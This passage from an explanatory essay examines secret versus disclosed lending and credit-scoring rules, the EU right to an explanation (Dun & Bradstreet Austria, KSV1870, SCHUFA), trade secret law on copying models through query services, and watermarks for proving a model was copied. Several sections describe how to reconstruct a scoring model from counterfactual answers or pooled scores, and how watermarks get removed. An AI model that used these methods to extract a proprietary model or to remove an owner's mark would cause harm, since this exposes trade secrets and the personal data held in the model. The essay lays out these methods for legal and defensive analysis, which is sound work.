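The researchers compared each payment with the amount they would have paid if they had known the person's true characteristics. They measured the typical size of the miss by root mean square error, averaged over all targets:

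| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Replacing a secret ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one would increase error by only 9.3%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%, respectively. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported about 8% instead of the 9.3% figure.

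Disclosure did less harm with the robust rule, but it still increased that rule's error by 11%. For an owner who has to disclose a rule, the more useful comparison is between the two disclosed rules, where the robust rule had 11% less error.

The 23% may not hold in other settings, for two reasons. In the paper's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose targets partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed, which they acknowledge tends to favour targets that are sensitive to gaming. The rules were also poor predictors to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose than a lender's good rule would. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1% larger.

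A check in the appendix raises a bigger doubt. It excludes participants who had earlier earned money for changing the same behaviours that the final rule measured. Among the rest, the ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when the rule was secret and $4.68 when it was disclosed, so disclosure no longer seemed to do any harm. Björkegren and colleagues call these results similar to their main ones. That is true of the robust rule's advantage over the ordinary one when both were disclosed, but not of the harm from disclosure.

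The $5.12 figure is suspicious because leaving out 189 of 1,344 weekly observations could not have raised the error that much from $3.78 if each observation counted equally. The average probably gives each rule the same weight, in which case a rule tested on very few people may have distorted it. The evidence that a robust rule does better under disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cost of disclosure.

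Robust rules could also increase gaming across a whole market. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows mathematically that making a score somewhat harder to game can have this effect when the score sets a price, such as an interest rate, and most of the variation in scores comes from gaming. Lenders trust the improved score more and offer larger discounts for high scores, so people have more reason to fake them. This does not happen when the score only ranks people for a fixed number of places.

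### Hiding a debt or paying it off

In the Kenyan experiment, every response to the income rule was gaming, because making more phone calls does not make anyone richer. The 2020 version of the paper says its model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome itself. Lenders use many features based on such behaviours.

The invented lender's rejected applicant, with income 4, debts 3 and three years of employment, would qualify with about $6,700 less debt. Suppose the loan is worth $1,000 to this applicant, moving the debt into a relative's name for a month costs the equivalent of $100 in trouble and favours, and paying it off costs $600 because the applicant has to sell a car cheaply. Both are worthwhile, but hiding the debt is cheaper and leaves the borrower as risky as before.

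Now suppose the lender also asks for bank statements that show how the applicant cleared the debt. Faking those might cost $1,500 in effort and risk, so the applicant sells the car instead. The lender has disclosed the same weights in both cases, but now the cheapest way to satisfy the rule also makes the applicant a safer borrower. Without knowing the rule, the applicant might have kept the debt and waited two years for a longer employment record.

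Some evidence suggests that disclosure can lead to real improvement. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman report an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Some received messages saying that they could see their FICO score, a common American credit score. These borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. But the messages did not disclose the formula behind the score.

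Disclosing a wrong score can do harm. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) found that people who saw wrong scores about themselves began to behave more as the scores predicted. Disclosure therefore works best if people can also get mistakes corrected.

Secrecy makes most sense for features that are easy to fake and do not affect the outcome, such as the number of texts someone sends. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case in which Colombia's government showed local officials the rule that decided who qualified for a social programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

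But a secret rule can also leak. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's secret rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Rejected applicants can pool the advice a lender gives them to reconstruct its rule. Secrecy may therefore fail to stop a determined fraudster while keeping an ordinary applicant from learning that paying off a debt would help.

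### People who misunderstand the rule

People who know a rule may not be able to use it well. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* that people who saw a model's feature weights tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were more uneven.

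In a laboratory experiment in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025), participants tried to stop an algorithm from guessing a personal characteristic. Learning how the algorithm worked helped them notice correlations but also made them overthink, and they chose the best strategy less often. The Kenyan rules had at most three features and came with an earnings calculator, so a disclosed scorecard with 20 features would probably be harder to game and harder for honest applicants to follow.

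These mistakes do not always help the owner. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse when people misjudge the weights than when they game the rule perfectly. Qualified people may put their effort into the wrong feature and fall short, while unqualified people may get in after doing more than they needed to.

### How secrecy can harm the lender

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied a lender that expects applicants to game its decision rule but keeps the rule hidden. They define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their own guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

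Suppose people who earn at least $20,000 repay their loans, and anyone can overstate their income by up to $10,000. A lender that expects this requires a stated income of $30,000. If it publishes that threshold, everyone who earns $20,000 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so every decision is correct.

Now suppose the lender keeps the bar secret and applicants believe it is $28,000. Those who earn between $20,000 and $28,000 claim $28,000, and the lender rejects them. Those who earn between $28,000 and $30,000 think they already qualify, so they tell the truth and are rejected too. The guess was only $2,000 too low, but the lender loses every good customer who earns less than $30,000. If applicants had guessed $2,000 too high, the lender would have lost only those earning between $20,000 and $22,000, who would have thought they couldn't reach the bar.

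Ghalme and colleagues simulated such responses with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. When applicants could learn from only a few past decisions, hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points, and the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a disclosed rule. Even when applicants had 4,096 past decisions to learn from, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about four points.

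Applicants with few useful contacts did worst. In one simulated case, a woman would have got a loan with her real figures, but nearly everyone she knew on the platform had failed to get one, so she misjudged the rule, changed her figures and was refused.

Frequently changing the rule does not necessarily solve the problem. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old rules. When γ is 0.9, this is a factor of ten.

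In the main Kenyan results, by contrast, the robust rule was more accurate when secret. This may be because payments rose gradually with each call or text, so a wrong guess changed a payment by only a few cents. With a lender's cut-off, a small misjudgement can lead to a refusal. The simulated lender also set its cut-off as if every applicant knew the rule. Ghalme and colleagues accept that secrecy sometimes reduces errors, and that a lender who could predict applicants' guesses could adjust its rule to them. That lender would have to find out what its applicants believe, whereas one that publishes its rule has a much better idea of what they are responding to.

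## An Austrian credit score and the right to an explanation

Companies in the European Union cannot always keep a decision rule secret. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The leading case on what they must receive is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided on 27 February 2025.

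The dispute began when a mobile operator refused a phone contract for €10 a month to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a bad risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, but refused to say more, citing a trade secret.

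The information it did give her also seemed wrong. The score she received showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done its duty, although the agency had provided no further information since the ruling. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help work out exactly what the agency had to tell her.

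### The expert's list

The expert thought CK should receive at least:

1. the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value she had been given for each factor
4. the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

So that she could check all this, the agency was also to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled, gives a fuller version of the list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In his account, the agency had to supply all the information on at least 25 comparable people, without anonymising it.

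An invented scorecard shows how close this comes to disclosing the whole model. It adds up a value for age (four bands), one for district (five groups) and one for time at the current address (three bands), so there are 12 secret values. The first four items on the list give CK the formula, the edges of the bands and her own three values, which leaves nine unknown. Suppose one of the other profiles describes someone in her age band and district who moved house more recently and scores 15 points less. The value for that person's address band must then be 15 below hers. Each of the other profiles also gives an equation, and nine suitable equations are enough to work out the remaining values.

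This is the same equation-solving attack as the one on the loan calculator, with real people instead of made-up applicants. Twenty-five people who resemble CK might include nobody from a rare band, which would leave gaps in her copy. But the fuller version of the list also includes the functions that turn personal data into factor values. With those functions and the formula, she would have the whole model and would not need the other profiles.

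The expert had a good reason for asking for so much. CK already suspected that the explanation did not match the real score, and she could not test that without something to compare it with. But meeting the request would have exposed the agency's model and the personal data of at least 25 strangers.

### What the Court decided

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the Austrian agency as well as from the phone operator.

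The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data (paragraph 58). So if the score behind the refusal did not come from equal weighting, the agency has to explain how it calculated that score (paragraph 65).

Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The central item on the expert's list would therefore not have satisfied the law by itself. The Court added that a company need not always disclose the full algorithm, but it was writing about complex formulas. For a rule as simple as the invented lender's, the formula and a sentence of commentary may well be the clearest explanation. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining (paragraph 61), so the owner of a large neural network has the same duty as the owner of a points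 table.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough for CK to be told to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62).

CK's position is much stronger than that of Eric Loomis, whose prison sentence was at stake. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the answers on his COMPAS questionnaire. EU law gives CK a separate right to check the data (paragraph 63) in addition to the right to an explanation.

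### Whether one answer can give away the model

The explanation that the Court suggested is a counterfactual, which is also what many attacks on lending models use. Whether a single one is dangerous depends on its wording. The invented lender's rejected applicant, with income 4, debts 3 and three years of employment, might receive any of these:

| Answer to the applicant | What a copier learns |
|---|---|
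| Lower debts would have helped | Debts count against applicants |
| Debts of 2.33 would have been low enough | One point on the decision boundary |
| Each unit of debt costs 3 points | The weight of debts |
| Debts of 2.33, an income of 5 or five years of employment would each have been enough | The whole rule, if it is linear |

The last answer reveals so much because each change makes up the same shortfall: one more unit of income, two-thirds of a unit less debt, or two more years of employment. The weights must be inversely proportional to these amounts, which makes them 2, −3 and 1, and any of the three points then gives the threshold of 4. So a single answer to one person can risk exposing the model, and it is the answer a conscientious lender would be most likely to write.

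An explanation exposes less of a score that is built from bands. With 12 criteria of five bands each, there are 48 steps between neighbouring bands. A letter that told someone how much the next better band on each criterion would have been worth would reveal at most 12 of them. The agency also may not know the cut-off, since the business that buys the score can set its own.

A legal explanation may reveal more than ordinary advice in one respect. A lender advising applicants can leave out things they cannot change, but CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. These may include her age and sex, and she may want to challenge their use even though she can't change them.

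The right of access also reveals information about the model, even without an explanation. CK is entitled to her own data and to the credit profile that the agency created from them, which together give one equation in the scorecard's unknown values. For the scorecard with 12 values, ten suitably different people who knew the bands could pool their data and scores and predict everyone else's score. When a score is simple and people share their data this way, an explanation therefore reveals less extra information than it seems to.

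A copier can't use this right like a query service, though. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, confirmed that the right depends on an actual automated decision that seriously affects the person asking. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had thought it enough that such scores can be decisive. The higher court overturned that judgment because nobody had established that a decision had been made about him. Germany's OLG München was similarly strict in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), refusing to stop a company from scoring someone who had not shown that any decision rested mainly on the score.

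Copiers who rely on this right therefore cannot use invented applicants, though they can still pool real people's letters. The restriction also hurts people with honest complaints. If an online shop quietly stops offering someone payment by invoice, that person may never learn there was a decision to ask about.

### Showing the secret to a judge

If a company believes that a proper explanation would disclose a trade secret or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). Austrian law generally gave people no right of access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the result of the weighing in advance (paragraph 75).

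That is a considerable change from how European courts used to treat credit scores. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled under the old data protection law that the secrecy of a score's formula and weights took priority over transparency (Blasek, 2025). Transparency does not automatically take priority now. A court may order full or partial disclosure, but the person must receive some information.

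Confidential review seems to me the wrong thing to judge by the formula alone, because its main use is to catch false explanations.

A judge, or an expert working for one, can run the real model on CK's data and check whether it produces the score that led to the refusal. They can then change one item at a time and check whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect. The formula and the 25 strangers' profiles stay in the court's file, and the explanation CK receives does not need added noise or rounding.

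The drawback is that CK has to trust the result. Richard de la Tour reports that the Vienna court worried she couldn't verify an explanation if only a judge saw the details. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive partly solves this problem in lawsuits about stolen secrets by letting a court limit access to a small group, bound to silence, that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. A similar arrangement would let CK's lawyer test the explanation without making the model public.

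Court review is also slow and expensive for a contract worth €10 a month. More than five years passed between the 2019 judgment in CK's favour and the Court's ruling on what it meant. Court review protects only the material that stays with the judge, so the secret is lost if the explanation given to CK contains the whole rule.

### How Austrian and German authorities apply the ruling

After the ruling, CK's case went back to the Vienna Administrative Court, which would decide what the agency had to give her. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had also paused at least one other complaint to wait for the ruling.

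Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association on 11 March, less than two weeks after the ruling. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that explanations must address the individual case. Companies that withhold information as secret may have to show it to the authority, and those that fail to explain or cooperate risk a fine.

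On 25 September, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied this standard to KSV1870, another credit agency. A man had used a service to apply for an energy contract. Within a minute, he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. By his account, KSV1870 had given the supplier a risk score of 403, where lower is better. Judging by a letter it sent later, the supplier automatically refuses anyone with a score of 400 or more.

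KSV1870 had sent him a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. It gave the agency four weeks to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which of his data it had used, what mathematical and statistical principles it had applied, and how each input influenced the result.

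KSV1870 had argued that its calculation method was a trade secret. The authority's legal reasoning does not weigh that claim separately, perhaps because the order requires principles and not the formula. This leaves open whether an agency must state the points for each input or may just rank the inputs. Only the points would be of much use to someone trying to copy the model, but they would also be much more useful than a ranking to someone who had missed the cut-off by four points.

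The authority also barred KSV1870 from calculating scores about this man for automated decisions without his consent. It accepted that the energy supplier needed to automate its decision, because the supplier receives at least 6,000 applications a month and the authority estimated that checking them by hand would take about 18 full-time employees. But the supplier still owed the man an explanation. Both companies could appeal, and an appeal normally suspends such an order. In its annual report, the Datenschutzbehörde describes a similar order of 14 October 2025 against a credit agency and says the decision was not yet final.

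In Germany, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a finance company €492,000 over automated refusals of credit card applications from people with good credit, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes the Hamburg and KSV1870 decisions as applications of the 2023 SCHUFA ruling. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) notes a further request for the Court of Justice to rule on automated credit scoring.

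### A credit score that people can calculate themselves

SCHUFA has since gone further than the ruling requires. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that in March 2026 the company introduced a score consumers can calculate themselves. According to SCHUFA, the score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for 12 criteria. Consumers see the same score as the companies that check them.

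This model is public, so nobody needs to extract it, and its publication weakens the claim that a credit agency cannot operate without a secret formula. SCHUFA may have less to lose from publication than a company that sells only a model, because it calculates scores from the records it holds on individuals, and a rival with the points table would still lack those records.

Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) describes complaints from people whose rating fell although their finances had not changed. One found the drop neither transparent nor justified. A person can add up 12 numbers correctly and still not know why a criterion is worth the points it gets, which supports the Court's view that a formula is not the same as an explanation.

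### The AI Act and American lenders

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, or a score that largely determines the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring, even if an employee makes the final decision. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For CK, that organisation would be the phone operator, which may know little about how the agency calculates its scores. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so she would probably still rely on the GDPR.

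The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so rejected borrowers probably cannot count on it before December 2027.

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting applicants, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary on the regulation advises against giving more than about four reasons, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a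 factor counted against the applicant.

The invented lender could therefore answer its rejected applicant with "debts" and "length of employment". This answer gives the top of a feature ranking without any numbers, and such rankings did not help copiers on average in the Tübingen experiments. It also doesn't tell the applicant that paying off about $6,700 would have been enough.

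## When copying through a public query service is unlawful

A competitor has no right to an explanation of someone else's credit score, so it has to rely on what the owner's service makes public. Whether it may use those outputs to build a copy depends mainly on trade secret law and the service's terms. The American case *Compulife v. Newman* addresses a similar question, but it concerns insurance prices rather than a machine-learning model.

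### 43 million quotes in four days

Compulife sells software for comparing life-insurance prices. It compiles insurers' rates, most of them public, into an encrypted database using a method that only the company knows. Anyone can get a free quote on its website by entering details such as age, sex and smoking status.

Some of Compulife's competitors hired a hacker, whose bot requested a quote for every possible combination of details in two ZIP codes, one in New York and one in Florida. It collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, and the competitors used them to answer visitors to their own websites. The table of quotes was in effect a surrogate for Compulife's service, and gave the same answers for everyone in those two areas until the rates changed.

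The first trial judge ruled for the competitors because each quote was public. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, overturned that judgment in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020). American law can protect a compilation of public facts as a trade secret, and the court reasoned that this protection would be worthless if a rival could lawfully copy the whole compilation one fact at a time.

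The fact that the website was public did not make the bot's methods proper. Compulife had implicitly allowed people to look up as many quotes as a human could, but a bot can collect far more. The court compared this to a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont chemical plant and took pictures that threatened to reveal a secret process. The court in that case found their method improper even though they had stayed in public airspace.

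The 2020 ruling called for a new trial on whether these competitors had taken enough data and whether they had used improper means. They lost, and the same appeals court upheld the result in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024). They owed $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages, and Compulife could collect the full amount from any of them.

Nobody knew what share of Compulife's database the defendants had taken. The trial court estimated that they took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. The appeals court accepted that this was enough to pose a competitive threat, because Compulife's revenue had fallen while its quotes kept appearing on the defendants' site.

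But in its 2024 ruling, the court also said that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate". It stressed that these competitors had copied the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, which their requests needed to work, and called their behaviour deceptive. The law firm Proskauer, in *court rules that scraping of public data by competitor constitutes trade secret* (2024), considers the holding specific to the circumstances of the dispute. It remains unclear whether making a large number of requests without deception would also have been unlawful.

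### From a table of prices to a decision rule

Each quote was a piece of the compilation that Compulife wanted to protect. A lender's decision, by contrast, is only evidence about its formula, and the number of decisions a copier collects is a poor guide to how much of the formula they have learned. The invented lender's whole rule could be worked out from four scores, which a person could request by hand in a few minutes, so its claim to a trade secret was weak from the start.

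Explaining the rule to applicants can weaken the claim further. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a woman's trade secret claim over ideas she had developed while using a public AI tool, because she had shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. A lender that puts its formula in a rejection letter has much the same problem, since the applicant usually has no such duty either.

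Copying a large language model can take millions of queries, which looks more like *Compulife*. However, providers of these models sell access for use by software as well as by people, so using a bot does not exceed the permission they give. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, points out that a paying customer has express permission to query, and argues that courts would have to extend *Compulife* to cover such a customer.

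The accusations against Moonshot and other developers may fit existing law better because they involve fraudulent accounts. Florida's trade secret statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so an owner who can prove it would not need to argue that there were too many queries.

Another difficulty is that a surrogate neural network has its own parameters. Compulife does not settle whether someone who trains new parameters to behave like the original model's has acquired the secret. The court's reliance on lost business could help an owner whose customers leave for the copy, but an owner can also lose customers to a rival that copied nothing.

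### The right to reverse engineer

Reverse engineering means working out how something was made by studying the finished product, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count it as an improper way to learn a secret. Working out the weights of a lender's model from its answers looks like a straightforward example. The Eleventh Circuit did not consider reverse engineering in Compulife in 2020 because the competitors did not argue that they had done it. Someone who copies a model will make that argument, and will have a better case than those competitors, because copying a model means inferring a rule instead of collecting a rival's data for resale.

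Article 3 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) allows people to learn a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn. A public loan calculator seems to qualify as a product available to the public, although a court might hesitate to call a service running on the lender's computer a product.

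The same article permits acquiring a secret where EU or national law requires or allows it. This should protect CK if the credit agency's explanation reveals part of its scoring method. Article 5 adds exceptions for freedom of expression and for exposing wrongdoing to protect the public interest, so an auditor who reconstructs a discriminatory lending rule has defences that a rival lender lacks.

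### What contract terms add

Major AI providers' contracts forbid customers to train competing systems on their models' outputs. If a customer does so, the provider can sue for breach of contract without proving that anything was secret. But as Tiwari notes, the contract binds only the customer who agreed to it. A company that buys the outputs from a data broker may not have broken any contract.

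Trade secret law can apply to such a buyer, because it covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone else obtained it improperly. The owner would still have to show that the original customer used improper means. In the United States, breaking the service's terms may not be enough, because the usual definition of improper means refers to breaching a duty to maintain secrecy. A promise not to train a competing model does not clearly create that duty.

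American copyright law can displace state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract, among other claims, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' posts to train Claude. On 30 March 2026, a federal judge held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims and sent the case back to a state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). She did not decide whether Anthropic had broken Reddit's terms. Her reasoning on displacement could also help Anthropic enforce its own terms against developers who copy Claude.

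Anti-hacking laws give little extra protection when the copier has a valid account. Compulife lost its claim under Florida's anti-hacking statute because its site had no technological barrier. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, contrasts Compulife with two earlier appeals that had significantly limited scrapers' liability under the federal anti-hacking law.

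A ban on extraction can also apply to an auditor who opens an account to test for discrimination. Tiwari proposes a federal law against large-scale extraction through authorised access that would not cover research, interoperability testing or competitive benchmarking. The two bills she describes as pending in Congress target only foreign copiers.

### Copyright and patents

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the method or rule behind it. A copier who trains a surrogate on a model's answers takes none of the model's code. Even copying code may not infringe copyright. Compulife's competitors copied 84% of its code, but only 27 of the 347 lines that the trial court considered protectable. The Eleventh Circuit sent the copyright claim back to the trial court in 2024 because that court had not considered whether the arrangement of the code as a whole deserved protection.

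The model's answers are also hard to protect. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Karim (2026) suggests in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that learning from Claude's or GPT's outputs may not infringe copyright.

Explanations written by people are different. Thomson Reuters' editors wrote summaries of legal rulings, and ROSS Intelligence used them to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, the American exception for certain kinds of unlicensed copying (National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*), even though ROSS never showed the summaries to its users. A credit agency whose staff wrote its explanations might therefore be able to stop a rival from training on the text, though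 not from using the facts in it.

Someone who copies a model through a public query service might still have a better argument than ROSS. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court accepted that copying can be justified when it is necessary to reach unprotected parts of a work. ROSS could have used the freely available rulings instead. Someone trying to learn a secret decision rule may have no source except the owner's answers, but building a direct competitor would count against them.

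A patent can cover a new technical method for training or running a model, and unlike a trade secret, it applies even to someone who discovers the method independently. But the owner must publish the invention, and a patent cannot cover a mathematical formula as such. A surrogate may also reach the same decisions by a different method. So a patent is little use to an owner that wants to keep its model's weights secret.

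Lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies turn to trade secret suits partly because other protection is scarce.

### Proving that a model is a copy

In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets taken by former xAI employees. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The case was about employees, not queries, but Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would also have found it hard to show that a particular secret shaped a model that even its builders do not fully understand.

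Copiers sometimes admit to copying. Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models (Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026)). Without an admission, shared mistakes are useful evidence. In an older software case that Mondaq describes, a rival's program had the same odd bugs as the original. Compulife's competitors had reproduced an already obsolete feature that treated New York as two jurisdictions.

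High fidelity alone is weak evidence of copying. If two models are each right on 95% of the same cases, they must agree on at least 90% of them, even without copying. Agreement on unusual wrong answers is more suspicious, although models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes independently.

### Hiding a watermark in the explanation

An owner can watermark a model in advance to help show later that it was copied. Many watermarks train the model to give a chosen wrong answer to a secret input, such as labeling a marked picture of a frog as an eagle. The owner later checks whether a suspected copy makes the same mistake. But this leaves a deliberate fault in the model, and someone falsely claiming ownership can find other pictures that the model happens to get wrong and pretend to have planted those errors.

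Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, hide the mark in a feature attribution instead:

1. The owner chooses a secret input, for example a picture, and divides it into parts.
2. Further training adjusts the model so that some parts count for the correct answer and others against it, in a pattern the owner has chosen. The answer itself stays correct.
3. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it versions of the picture with parts blacked out and records the probability it gives the correct answer each time.
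4. A LIME-style calculation turns these probabilities into a weight for each part. The plus and minus signs of the weights form the extracted pattern, which the owner compares with the original.

The owner computes this explanation from the suspect service's answers, so the service does not have to offer explanations itself. *StealthMark* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that outline structures in medical images, where the LIME explanation forms a QR code.

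Shao and colleagues tested an image classifier and GPT-2, an older language model. After marking the models, they tried several ways of removing the mark:

| Model tested | Pattern matched, image classifier | Pattern matched, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model without the mark | 39–66% | 38–52% |
| Marked model after further training | over 85% | over 85% |
| After deleting up to 40% of its neurons | over 90% | over 90% |
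| After someone added a second mark | 90% | 91% |
| After an attempt to train the mark away | 89% | 97% |

The mark usually lowered the image classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but by up to 3.5 points when the pattern was long. If someone adds a second mark, the first survives, but both parties can then claim the model. Shao and colleagues suggest registering marks with a trusted body that records the date.

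The test flags a model as a copy if a match at least as strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. None of the 56 comparisons with unmarked models produced a false match, but the true false-match rate could still be about 5%. Even 1% is high for an accusation of theft, since an owner who tested 1,000 models that were not copies would expect ten false matches. All the freshly marked models would still have been flagged at a cutoff of one in a million, so the owner could use that cutoff with little loss in detection.

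The statistical test can also be misleading because it detects any relationship between the two patterns, including a reversed one. One unmarked language model came close to the cutoff while matching only 38% of the pattern, less than the 50% expected by chance. An owner should therefore also require a match well above 50%.

If the suspect's service returns only labels, the owner needs many more queries. Using a pattern of 256 parts, Shao and colleagues got a 57% match with 256 altered images for both marking and testing, and a 95% match with 4,096. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, argue that labels alone carry too little information for a robust mark that does not reduce accuracy. They propose using the model's several most likely answers.

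### Marks that pass into a surrogate

All the removal attempts in the table start with the owner's parameters, as if someone had stolen the file. A surrogate trained on answers starts with different parameters, and its training data may contain nothing like the secret picture. The survival rates are therefore weak evidence about whether the mark would survive model extraction. The mark can also be hidden only in a complicated model. The invented lender's attributions follow directly from its model's weights, so the lender could not add a pattern to them without changing its lending rule.

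In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues copied image classifiers with 25,000 queries and tested whether four existing watermarks, all of which rely on planted answers, carried over to the surrogates. Two worked about 99% of the time, a third worked about 40% of the time, and the fourth did no better than in an unmarked model. Their own removal method then reduced all four success rates below those of unmarked models. The team's own watermark still worked at least 70% of the time after both copying and removal.

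An owner can also look for traces of its private training data in a suspected copy, which requires no change to its own model. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate images. It tests whether the suspect model shows signs of having been trained on the owner's private records, and whether those signs are stronger than in public models that never had the records. Each test has a cutoff of one in a million, and the method still worked after the stolen model was trained further. The method is a form of membership inference, so the memorisation that helps an owner prove theft can also expose the people in the data. Training with differential privacy would protect those people but leave the owner with less evidence.
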